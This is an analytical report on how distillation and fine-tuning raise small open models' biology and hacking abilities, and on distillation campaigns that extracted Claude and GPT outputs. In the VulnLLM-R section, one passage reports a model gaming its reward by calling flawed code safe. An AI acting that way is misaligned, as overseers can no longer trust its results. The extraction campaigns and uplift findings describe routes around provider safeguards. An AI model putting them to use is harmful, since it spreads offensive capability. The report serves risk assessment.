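The most important limit for small models is that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning. Reinforcement learning is good at improving how a model uses what it knows, but it teaches facts slowly. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved several other sets of biology text. Wallace and colleagues say that further pretraining, perhaps on the removed documents, might achieve more than their method did.

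OpenAI also reports evidence that reducing the biology text in gpt-oss's training data made little difference. Its o4-mini model, which was trained on the full amount, scored about the same as gpt-oss on general tests and did no better in biology. OpenAI suggests that a misuser might therefore gain little by putting the text back. The comparison is weak because the two models may differ in many other ways, and only an experiment that restored the missing text to gpt-oss could settle the question.

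### Why the gains were smaller than in mathematics

These results look modest compared with those in mathematics. Training on LIMO's few hundred examples more than tripled a model's score on AIME 2024, while gpt-oss still performed worse than experts at finding laboratory errors after OpenAI's much larger effort. One explanation is that biology depends more on knowledge. This is supported by OpenAI's scores for its two models, measured without tools and at the highest reasoning setting where applicable.

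| Test | gpt-oss-20b (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.7 | 16.8 |

The smaller gpt-oss model almost matches the larger one in mathematics, despite having less than a fifth as many parameters, but it answers fewer than half as many factual questions correctly. OpenAI attributes the weaker factual scores to the model's size and says that browsing helps.

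Another explanation is that gpt-oss had less room to improve. LIMO started from a model that had not yet learned to reason at length, whereas OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning. The security results support this explanation, because the gains there were even smaller even though contest puzzles depend less on stored facts. The chemistry experiment on harmless answers also fits, because Llama 3.3 70B was not a reasoning model and gained a good deal.

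Both explanations are probably partly right, but they have different implications for safety. If knowledge is the obstacle, small models will have more trouble with biology than with mathematics unless they can find the missing facts elsewhere. If gpt-oss was already close to its ceiling, the result applies mainly to that model. An open model that its developer trained less thoroughly could gain far more from the same fine-tuning, so a small gain for gpt-oss doesn't justify skipping the test on other models.

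### Biology tests of other open models and of newer frontier models

Smaller open models had raised concern before OpenAI's study. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen were open-weight, and nine of those had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. In biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most of the 18 belonged in its "yellow zone", where it recommends stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, though a developer cannot control deployment once it has published the weights.

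The Shanghai results show a similar split between knowledge and practice. On its overall scale, the lab rated finding errors in biological procedures as a lower risk than hazardous biological knowledge and reasoning. However, the knowledge test also measured how readily models refused, so its rating reflects both capability and willingness to answer.

Open models have since improved a great deal. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests. But that model is very large, and the gpt-oss study is a reason not to infer biological ability from reasoning scores. On SecureBio's four tests, gpt-oss had matched o3 by August 2025. To show that a small model has surpassed o3 in biology more generally, a tester would need to fine-tune it and also give it the laboratory-procedure tests.

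o3 is now a dated point of comparison. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on newer versions of the same four tests. It scored 52.0% on virology troubleshooting, where experts averaged 22%. It outscored every expert on that test, and every expert on the other three except one specialist who had answered only two questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 68% on the test of rare specialist knowledge, and on three of the four tests it outscored every model SecureBio had tested before.

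These closed models could be much better teachers than o3, which OpenAI's team used to prepare some of its biology training data. The same Llama model gained more from a stronger teacher in the chemistry experiment, so the 2025 result may understate what gpt-oss could learn today.

The progress also makes it harder to use this kind of test to show that a model is below High. OpenAI could argue this for gpt-oss partly because the model failed at laboratory troubleshooting. A developer whose open model beats the experts on every such test would need other evidence, such as trials in which novices attempt real laboratory work. Even extensive testing may not provide enough evidence. As Zhang notes, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

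## Distilled and specialised models in computer security

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's solutions to hacking puzzles, but gpt-oss did not improve. In November 2026 the company published another distillation experiment in computer security, in which the form of the teacher's text made a large difference. By then, other teams had trained small security models on the output of open-weight teachers. Software can check many answers in computer security, as it can in mathematics, but security skills are much closer to what an attacker needs than mathematical skills are.

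### Full traces against summaries

The Frontier Model Forum calls reasoning traces a prime target for distillers, and OpenAI shows its customers only summaries of them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a test of how much more a model learns from full traces than from summaries. The teacher, a model in the class of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, did programming and defensive security work. OpenAI trained one copy of a starting model on the summaries and another on the full traces. Both then went through a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

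The scores below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the experiment. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test. The reasoning budget limits the weighted number of tokens the student may write.

| Test | Reasoning budget (tokens) | Reinforcement learning | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on full traces (%) |
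|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 | before | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 | after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | about 16,000 | after | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With the largest budget, the student trained on full traces scored highest on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. Its teacher had done only programming and defensive work, but ExploitBench measures a skill that attackers use. OpenAI concludes that enough full traces of authorised work can teach skills that apply well beyond that work, and that protecting the traces limits this transfer. Similarly, in the chemistry experiment, harmless answers raised a student's scores on weapons tasks.

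The advantage of training on full traces depended on a large token budget. On ExploitBench, raising the budget from about 16,000 to about 520,000 tokens added 8.2 points for the student trained on summaries and 22.4 points for the one trained on full traces. The full traces probably taught the student to work through a problem at length, so with a small budget it often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Needing a large budget is a constraint for someone with modest hardware, because at 30 tokens per second, ignoring OpenAI's weighting, 16,000 tokens take about nine minutes and 520,000 take nearly five hours.

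At the largest budget, reinforcement learning affected scores more than the choice of training text did. It raised the summary-trained student's score on SEC-bench Pro from 1.5% to 30.6%. On both tests, that student's final score was well above the other student's score before reinforcement learning.

The reported results omit the starting model's own scores, so they show that full traces were better than summaries but not how much the student gained from either. If the starting model would have scored 25% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning alone, the summaries added almost nothing; if it would have scored 5%, they added a great deal. The student's size is also missing, so it may not have been a small model. OpenAI used one starting model and one training procedure, and says it will vary both later. The company also has a commercial interest in protecting its traces.

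### What hiding the traces can achieve

If other students behave the same way, hiding the traces weakens a distilled model but leaves it with much of the ability. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 73% as high as the student trained on full traces on ExploitBench and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports more generally that some defences that seem effective straight after distillation fail once the student goes through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures only partly fit this finding, because reinforcement learning narrowed the advantage of full traces from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but widened it from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench.

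Hiding reasoning traces also achieves little if customers can extract them from the model. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Hiding a model's reasoning also causes problems for honest customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong, so hiding it lets a faulty process run for longer. According to 日本時事新聞, if a developer's software changes an earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI's system now discards the reasoning that followed. The model then has to reason again, which takes time and money and can make the answer worse.

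None of this affects open-weight teachers, whose full output anyone can read. The two small security models described below learned mainly from such teachers, so hiding reasoning traces at OpenAI would have done little to prevent either model.

### Recognising a flaw in selected code

To find a flaw in software, an attacker or defender has to pick out the code worth examining, then recognise the flaw and confirm that it is real. Small models have done best when someone else has already picked out the code.

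In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason about a piece of code and name the type of flaw it contains, if any. The main teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a smaller open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. The training set drew on about 13,000 pieces of code in Python, C and C++, roughly half of them flawed. For each piece, the team asked both teachers eight times and kept the shortest reasoning trace that reached the right answer. When every attempt failed, they wrote general guidance on that type of flaw and asked again, which gave about 30% more usable examples.

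They scored the models with a measure called F1, which combines precision P, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of real flaws it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a model finds 80% of the flaws but half of its alarms are false, its F1 is about 0.62. The student had a higher F1 than both of its teachers, as well as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also beat them in Java, although its training set contained no Java.

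Students rarely beat their teachers, and distillation alone does not explain why this one did. Nie and colleagues also discarded the teachers' mistakes and added human knowledge through the written guidance. The student had an advantage over the general models too, because most test questions came from the same collections as its training examples, so it could learn how those collections label code. The team removed overlapping passages and tested some types of flaw absent from training, which reduces this advantage but probably doesn't eliminate it.

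Discarding wrong traces and adding guidance improved the student model, whereas the s1 team had kept wrong answers in its mathematics set. Nie and colleagues think the results differed because their starting model lacked security knowledge and had to learn correct facts as well as a way of working. Training on a general set of 17,000 reasoning examples in mathematics, science and programming did not help. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught this model something new rather than only drawing out an existing ability.

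This project used summaries differently from OpenAI's experiment. After training the student on full traces, the team trained it again on R1's summaries of them, which raised its scores and cut its average answer to 362 tokens. Because the student had already learned from the full traces, this isn't evidence that summaries alone would be enough. It does suggest that judging a short piece of code takes little reasoning, and majority voting over repeated attempts also brought hardly any gain. Exploiting a flaw takes many more steps, which may be why long traces and large budgets helped so much on ExploitBench.

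Reinforcement learning made this student worse. The model got a higher reward for calling code safe than for naming the wrong type of flaw, and it began to miss many more flaws. Nie and colleagues blame the design of the rewards, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, but it shows that reinforcement learning takes some skill.

Small models with no special security training can recognise some serious flaws too. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model that it said had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested eight cheap or open-weight models on flaws that Anthropic had featured, giving them only the relevant code and some background on the program. Fort's company, AISLE, sells AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the article's conclusion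 that the system around a model matters more than the model.

All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD in a single try, without any tools. A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. The table gives Fort's grades for the OpenBSD flaw and the models' results when Fort later showed them the repaired FreeBSD code.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe |
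|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | C | 0 of 3 tries |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | B+ | not reported |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | F | 2 of 3 tries |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | A+ | 3 of 3 tries |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | B− | 0 of 3 tries |
| Kimi K2 | about 1,000 | A− | 0 of 3 tries |
| Codestral 2508 | undisclosed | D | 1 of 3 tries |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | undisclosed | C+ | not reported |

Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Qwen3 32B correctly judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw but called the OpenBSD code secure. Size did not reliably predict performance, since R1 did worse than a Gemma model with less than a twentieth of its parameters. But each grade is based on one answer about one flaw, which is too little evidence to rank the models.

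### False alarms

Fort tested the repaired code because a reader had pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in it. The six models that Fort retested found the original flaw in all 18 tries, but they also raised a false alarm on the repaired code in 12 of 18. A model that called everything flawed would have had a perfect score on the original FreeBSD test, so eight successes out of eight are weaker evidence than they seem. They are still some evidence of ability, because the models' explanations identified the actual error. Fort accepts that the wording of the request probably encouraged the models to look for problems.

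Another of Fort's tests used a short piece of harmless code that looks flawed. Here gpt-oss-20b gave the right answer, but gpt-oss-120b and many of the frontier models of the time did not. On the repaired code, gpt-oss-120b was right and gpt-oss-20b was wrong, so neither is reliably better at recognising safe code.

False alarms matter far more in a whole program than in a test where half of the examples are flawed. Write π for the share of functions (the small units that make up a program) that are flawed, R for recall, and f for the share of sound functions that the model wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then

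$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) f}$$

A high F1 on Nie and colleagues' test does not guarantee a useful tool, because more than half of the test examples contained flaws, and a model's alarms are less reliable when flaws are rarer. For example, if a model catches 90% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, 90% of its alarms are correct in a test with equal numbers of each. If only one function in a thousand is flawed, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

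### Searching a whole program

The team therefore also tested the 7-billion-parameter student on five complete programs from a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The organisers had modified the programs to contain known flaws. Supporting software went through each program function by function and gave the student related code, and the student could ask for more. To teach it to do this, Nie and colleagues trained it further on demonstrations by o3, which was better at using tools than the two open teachers. OpenAI does not reveal o3's raw reasoning, so the demonstrations could contain only the steps and tool requests visible to customers.

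With the same supporting software, the student found about as many flaws as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had the lowest false-alarm rate of the three. It finished each program within an hour on one graphics card. CodeQL, a widely used scanner that relies on fixed rules, found only two flaws across the five programs.

In one program with 3,347 functions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. The scoring favoured models that flag many functions, because a model received credit for a flaw if it flagged any function that the official repair had changed. A model that flagged 55% of functions at random, about Claude's rate, would get credit for 55% of the flaws whose repair changed one function and 80% of those whose repair changed two. The larger models' recall therefore overstates how much they would help someone who has to check each alarm.

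The student was weakest on Nginx, a popular web server, where it missed some flaws that involved distant parts of the program. The larger models caught some of these without seeing the relevant code, apparently by using prior knowledge of Nginx, which Nie and colleagues suspect was in the models' training data. A small model can store less of this knowledge, but supporting software can supply some of it by retrieving more of the program.

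The best evidence of practical ability is that the student, with its supporting software, found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of five popular projects. This goes well beyond recognising a known flaw in selected code. How much work the student saves depends on how many false alarms someone had to reject to confirm those 15.

AISLE's first test, by contrast, did not involve searching a whole program, as Fort makes clear. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for often citing the test as if it had. A second replication, covered in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it is not evidence about small models.

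AISLE then built a scanner that runs cheap models over larger amounts of code. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the company tested the scanner with six models on known flaws and on repaired code before searching for new flaws. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B on about 50 FreeBSD files, a small part of the operating system. Both models had spotted the flaw when Fort showed them the right function. Both seemed to miss it in the first run of this larger search, but a second run cast doubt on that result.

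### Hacking contests

Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Hacking contests go further, because players must exploit a deliberately flawed program to recover hidden text. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained three Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters for these contests, with the open-weight chat model DeepSeek-V3-0324 as the teacher.

Contest systems often go offline after the event, which leaves models nowhere to practise. The team had the teacher simulate contest sessions from players' published accounts and kept those that ended with the right answer. This produced 9,464 training examples without using a real target. The table gives the share of puzzles each student solved on one try, before and after training.

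| Student (billions of parameters) | School level, 91 puzzles (%) | University level, 192 puzzles (%) | Professional level, 40 puzzles (%) | All 323 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41.8 → 64.8 | 1.6 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 23.2 |
| 14 | 60.4 → 73.6 | 2.6 → 9.9 | 12.5 → 20.0 | 20.1 → 29.1 |
| 32 | 65.9 → 82.4 | 4.7 → 13.5 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 33.4 |

The largest student solved 71 puzzles before training and 108 after. Training closed 75% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 37.2%, and 54% of the gap to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 43.3%. Zhuo and colleagues describe the student as matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is generous, since the student solved about 12 fewer puzzles.

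Most of the successes were on school-level puzzles. On the professional puzzles, the largest student went from solving two to solving seven, and the 14-billion-parameter student solved eight. These counts are too small to rank the two students, but all three sizes improved at every level of difficulty.

These student models needed more than the thousand examples that had been enough for much of the gain in mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% at school level when trained on a tenth of the contest puzzles, slightly below its starting point, and 73.6% when trained on all of them. Its university-level score rose from 5.7% to 9.9% when the training data included three simulated sessions for each published account instead of one.

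Training in a related skill did not help. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to repair software solved 12.7% of the puzzles, compared with 23.2% for a general Qwen model of the same size and generation. After training on the simulated sessions, the specialised model reached 26.3%. This resembles the chemistry results, where training in distant branches of the subject recovered much less of the gap.

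The gains also contrast with OpenAI's failure to improve gpt-oss by distillation, probably because gpt-oss already had extensive training in similar skills.

A contest puzzle is easier than an attack because the player knows that the program has a flaw, the program is usually small, and recovering the hidden text confirms that an attempt has worked. When OpenAI tested whole operations on simulated networks in 2025, every model scored 0% without hints. Newer models are far more capable than the ones OpenAI tested and than both Claude models in this comparison. Zhuo and colleagues warn that their method could lower the barrier to offensive as well as defensive use.

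### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open model can also try to limit its hacking ability before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the offensive capabilities of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, amid growing fears about AI-assisted hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights.

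The removal may have left a good deal of hacking ability in place, because it seems to have come late. Kimi's technical blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot probably filtered only the additional training and kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The additional training also included large amounts of reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Skill at operating computers and writing programs also helps with hacking, and a developer can hardly remove it from a model sold for programming. Such skills don't always carry over, as the software-repair model in the *Cyber-Zero* tests shows, but that model's training was much narrower.

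K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, so it is far too large for a home computer, and most people could not afford to retrain it. But anyone who can run it could use it as an open-weight teacher for much smaller models.

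## Large-scale extraction from Claude and GPT models

DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and the Kimi models, so people can train small models on text from them. According to American companies and government agencies, these large open models had learned from Claude and GPT without permission. If that is right, an ability can pass from a closed frontier model to a large open model, and then to a small one.

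### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says that it linked the accounts to the companies through technical records, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same operators on their platforms. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

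In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. According to a news report carried by the stock-exchange operator Euronext, this campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day.

Defense One (2026) quotes a February letter in which OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to members of a House committee on China. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a different operation, which targeted the reasoning that OpenAI hides from its customers. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* reports that OpenAI first noticed the operation on 1 July and saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and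 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it is unsure whether all of the activity was related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution, citing security.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter, and Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request in July for comment on its Kimi K3 model. The Chinese embassy called the White House's version of the allegations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 9 September, China's commerce ministry said that the American accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic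 agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to false accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's defence of the technique does not address.

Nobody outside the companies has checked the numbers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), labels them unverified allegations by the providers. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest, because cheap open models compete with theirs, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) connected the dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's stock-market listing and to doubts about whether a frontier company can defend its lead. Commercial interest could also discourage such allegations, since a company about to sell shares has little to gain from announcing that rivals can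 copy its product.

### From a closed model to a small open one

The route to a small model has several steps, and the public evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company collects a closed model's answers | Providers and US agencies allege it, with some detail but no published records |
| The company trains a large model on those answers | US agencies assert it; timing and the models' behaviour give some support |
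| The large model becomes more capable as a result | Inferred, and experts disagree about how much |
| The company publishes the large model's weights | Documented for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| Someone trains a smaller model on the large model's text | Documented for DeepSeek-R1 and others |

The main official source for the training step is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse the four companies that Anthropic named and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, of making distillation the core of their AI development. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models each company used but do not explain how the agencies know.

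Some of the advisory's details are odd. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025, and Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1. DeepSeek may have used these three for later versions, but it could not have used them to train the original R1 or its six students. GPT-4o came out before R1 but was far weaker than R1 at competition mathematics, so it can hardly have been the main source of that skill. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot did not need unauthorised access to learn from it.

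Circumstantial evidence also comes from some Chinese models' outputs, which identify the models as Claude. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, attributes this to training on Claude's text. This suggests that such text reached the training data, but not how much of it did or whether it helped. The evidence about MiniMax is stronger, because Anthropic says it watched the campaign from data collection to the finished model's launch and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product plans.

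The later steps are much better documented, with examples including the six models distilled from R1 and the small security models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes in *China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026) that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities into a new model, others can freely distill them from it.

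A full demonstration would have to show that an open model gained a particular ability from Claude's text and then passed it to a small student. SCSP says its diagram of the route illustrates the mechanism and does not trace a chain for every model. The small student may also end up with much less of the ability than Claude has, because the open model's copy is already imperfect and a second round of distillation can lose more. R1's smallest student, for example, fell far short of R1 in programming.

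The large open model isn't necessary either, since Kaunismaa and colleagues trained their chemistry student models directly on Claude's answers. But an open model makes the process much easier to repeat, because no provider can cut off access to a model someone has already downloaded.

Anthropic says that all three campaigns it described in February targeted programming, software tool use and the ability to carry out long tasks. Biology and chemistry do not appear in its list of targets or in the agencies' lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The campaigns therefore seem most relevant to computer security, where OpenAI found that training on ordinary programming and defensive work could produce a model fairly good at exploiting software flaws.

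### Do the resulting models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that American companies build into their systems, but its post includes no test of this claim. A White House memorandum from April 2026 makes the stronger claim that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

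The claim is true almost by definition for filters, monitoring and account bans. These operate outside the model, on the company's servers, so a student model cannot learn them from Claude's text. But every model that people can download and run themselves lacks these protections, whether or not its developer used distillation.

What a distilled model refuses, however, depends a good deal on what its developer wants. Even if the student picks up few refusals from the teacher's text, the developer can add safety training, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude write replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to teach its own models to steer away from those subjects.

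The experiments on smaller students give mixed support to Anthropic's claim, because results for R1's students varied across tests, and fine-tuning without a teacher can also weaken refusals. A better test would train the same large model with and without Claude's text and compare what the two versions refuse. CNAS describes this design for measuring capability gains, but notes that analysts have neither the Chinese companies' starting models nor their training data.

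Anthropic's prediction is reasonable, but when it comes true, distillation may not be the cause. The published accounts also do not establish that anyone removed safeguards deliberately. These questions matter less for small open models, because users can remove any refusals that survive distillation.

### How much does distillation explain?

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman call the size of the effect unclear and disputed, though they favour sanctions against the companies. They note that adding another model's text to a training process is difficult and does not always improve the result.

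CNAS argues that the effect is large, partly because so much text was involved. It cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. CNAS says the exchanges would exceed that by orders of magnitude even if their tokens were divided among the three companies.

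That is an overstatement, since an equal share would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set, and the shares were far from equal. The table applies Lambert's range to each company's exchanges. It assumes exchanges were the same length in every campaign, including Alibaba's, which the original estimate did not cover.

| Company | Exchanges reported (millions) | Estimated tokens (billions) | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
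|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 1.4–3.8 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 | 32–85 | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 13 | 122–325 | 19–51 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 | 270–720 | 42–113 |

DeepSeek's share is smaller than the set it used for R1. But volume is an imperfect guide to effect, since 150,000 exchanges would be more than enough for an experiment like s1, and millions of repetitive exchanges might add little.

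CNAS also argues that competitive, well-funded companies would not run such campaigns unless they were worthwhile. This shows that the companies expected some benefit, but is weak evidence of its size. Wildeford and Bearman think the expected cost was trivial compared with the value of what the companies obtained. If so, a campaign would have been worth running even for a modest gain.

The remaining evidence from CNAS is more direct but still limited. A researcher at Fudan University said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, which CNAS reads as a reference to distillation. China's industry for supplying expert training data is also less developed, so its developers may need other models' answers more. Epoch AI found that publicly available distilled models improved meaningfully on specific benchmarks. This agrees with the results for R1's students, but a small student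 with a much stronger teacher has more to gain than a laboratory whose model is already close to the frontier.

Stanislav Fort, who ran AISLE's tests of small models on software flaws, is among the sceptics, arguing that text without the teacher's probabilities is an inefficient way to teach. That is true, but models distilled from R1 did very well on text alone, so inefficiency is mainly a problem when text is scarce or expensive. The more serious obstacle to copying Claude or GPT may be that the companies hide the full reasoning traces.

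Lambert bases a different objection on how developers now build models. Distilled text is useful mainly in an early stage of fine-tuning, which uses about a million prompts to give a model its first habits of reasoning. A long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning follows and accounts for a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and open models may be easier to learn from. Lambert does think distillation can help a laboratory enter a new field, such as the research-level physics problems on which American models are far ahead.

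Lambert also concludes from the timing that Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' advisory. Both would be partly right if Moonshot added a large amount of Fable 5 data late in training and gained little from it. Neither Lambert nor the agencies have published evidence that would settle the question.

Comparing the finished models reveals little about how much distillation contributed. On SCSP's combined index, Chinese models trailed American ones by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 by November. SCSP says that converging scores do not prove a cause, because benchmarks cannot separate a company's own engineering from what it gained by distillation. CNAS's comparison of individual subjects has the same problem. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than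 in abstract puzzles, which could mean that those skills are easier to copy or that Chinese developers put more work into them.

Lambert's account, in which distillation gave an early boost that matters less as developers use more reinforcement learning, seems the most plausible, although the public evidence cannot rule out a larger effect. Both possibilities are a problem for the view that protecting a frontier model keeps others from gaining its abilities. A large effect would mean that Anthropic and OpenAI failed to protect their models well enough to prevent distillation. If the effect is small, Chinese developers can build strong open teachers mostly by themselves, and better protection of Claude and GPT would do little to keep those teachers away from people training small models.

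### The US government's response

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. It accuses foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate campaigns to distil American frontier models, though Defense One notes that it names no company. The Next Web reports that the memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and looking for ways to hold the distillers accountable. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, it also concedes that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals.

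In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use and share what they find with other model providers and cloud platforms. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. This could harm honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects, since they might not notice that their answers had become worse.

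Congress is also considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Existing export rules may not be enough. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune that querying a model through an API does not count as exporting it.

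Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models. Even if the American measures work, they apply only to companies copying closed models. Sanctions might discourage the next extraction campaign, but someone who trains a small model on text generated by R1 needs nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI.

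## How long frontier performance takes to reach a home computer

Researchers can measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones without settling how much the open models learned from Claude or GPT. This lag bears on the prediction that smaller models will stay too weak to be dangerous. If an ability that appears in a frontier model in spring runs on home computers by winter, guarding the frontier model mostly delays wider access to that ability.

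Some published estimates of the lag compare closed models with the best open-weight models of any size, which need a rack of servers. Others compare them with open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card. The lag for home computers is always at least as long as the lag for open models of any size, because that group includes the models that fit on one card.

### Counting the days

The simplest way to compute a lag is to subtract one date from another:

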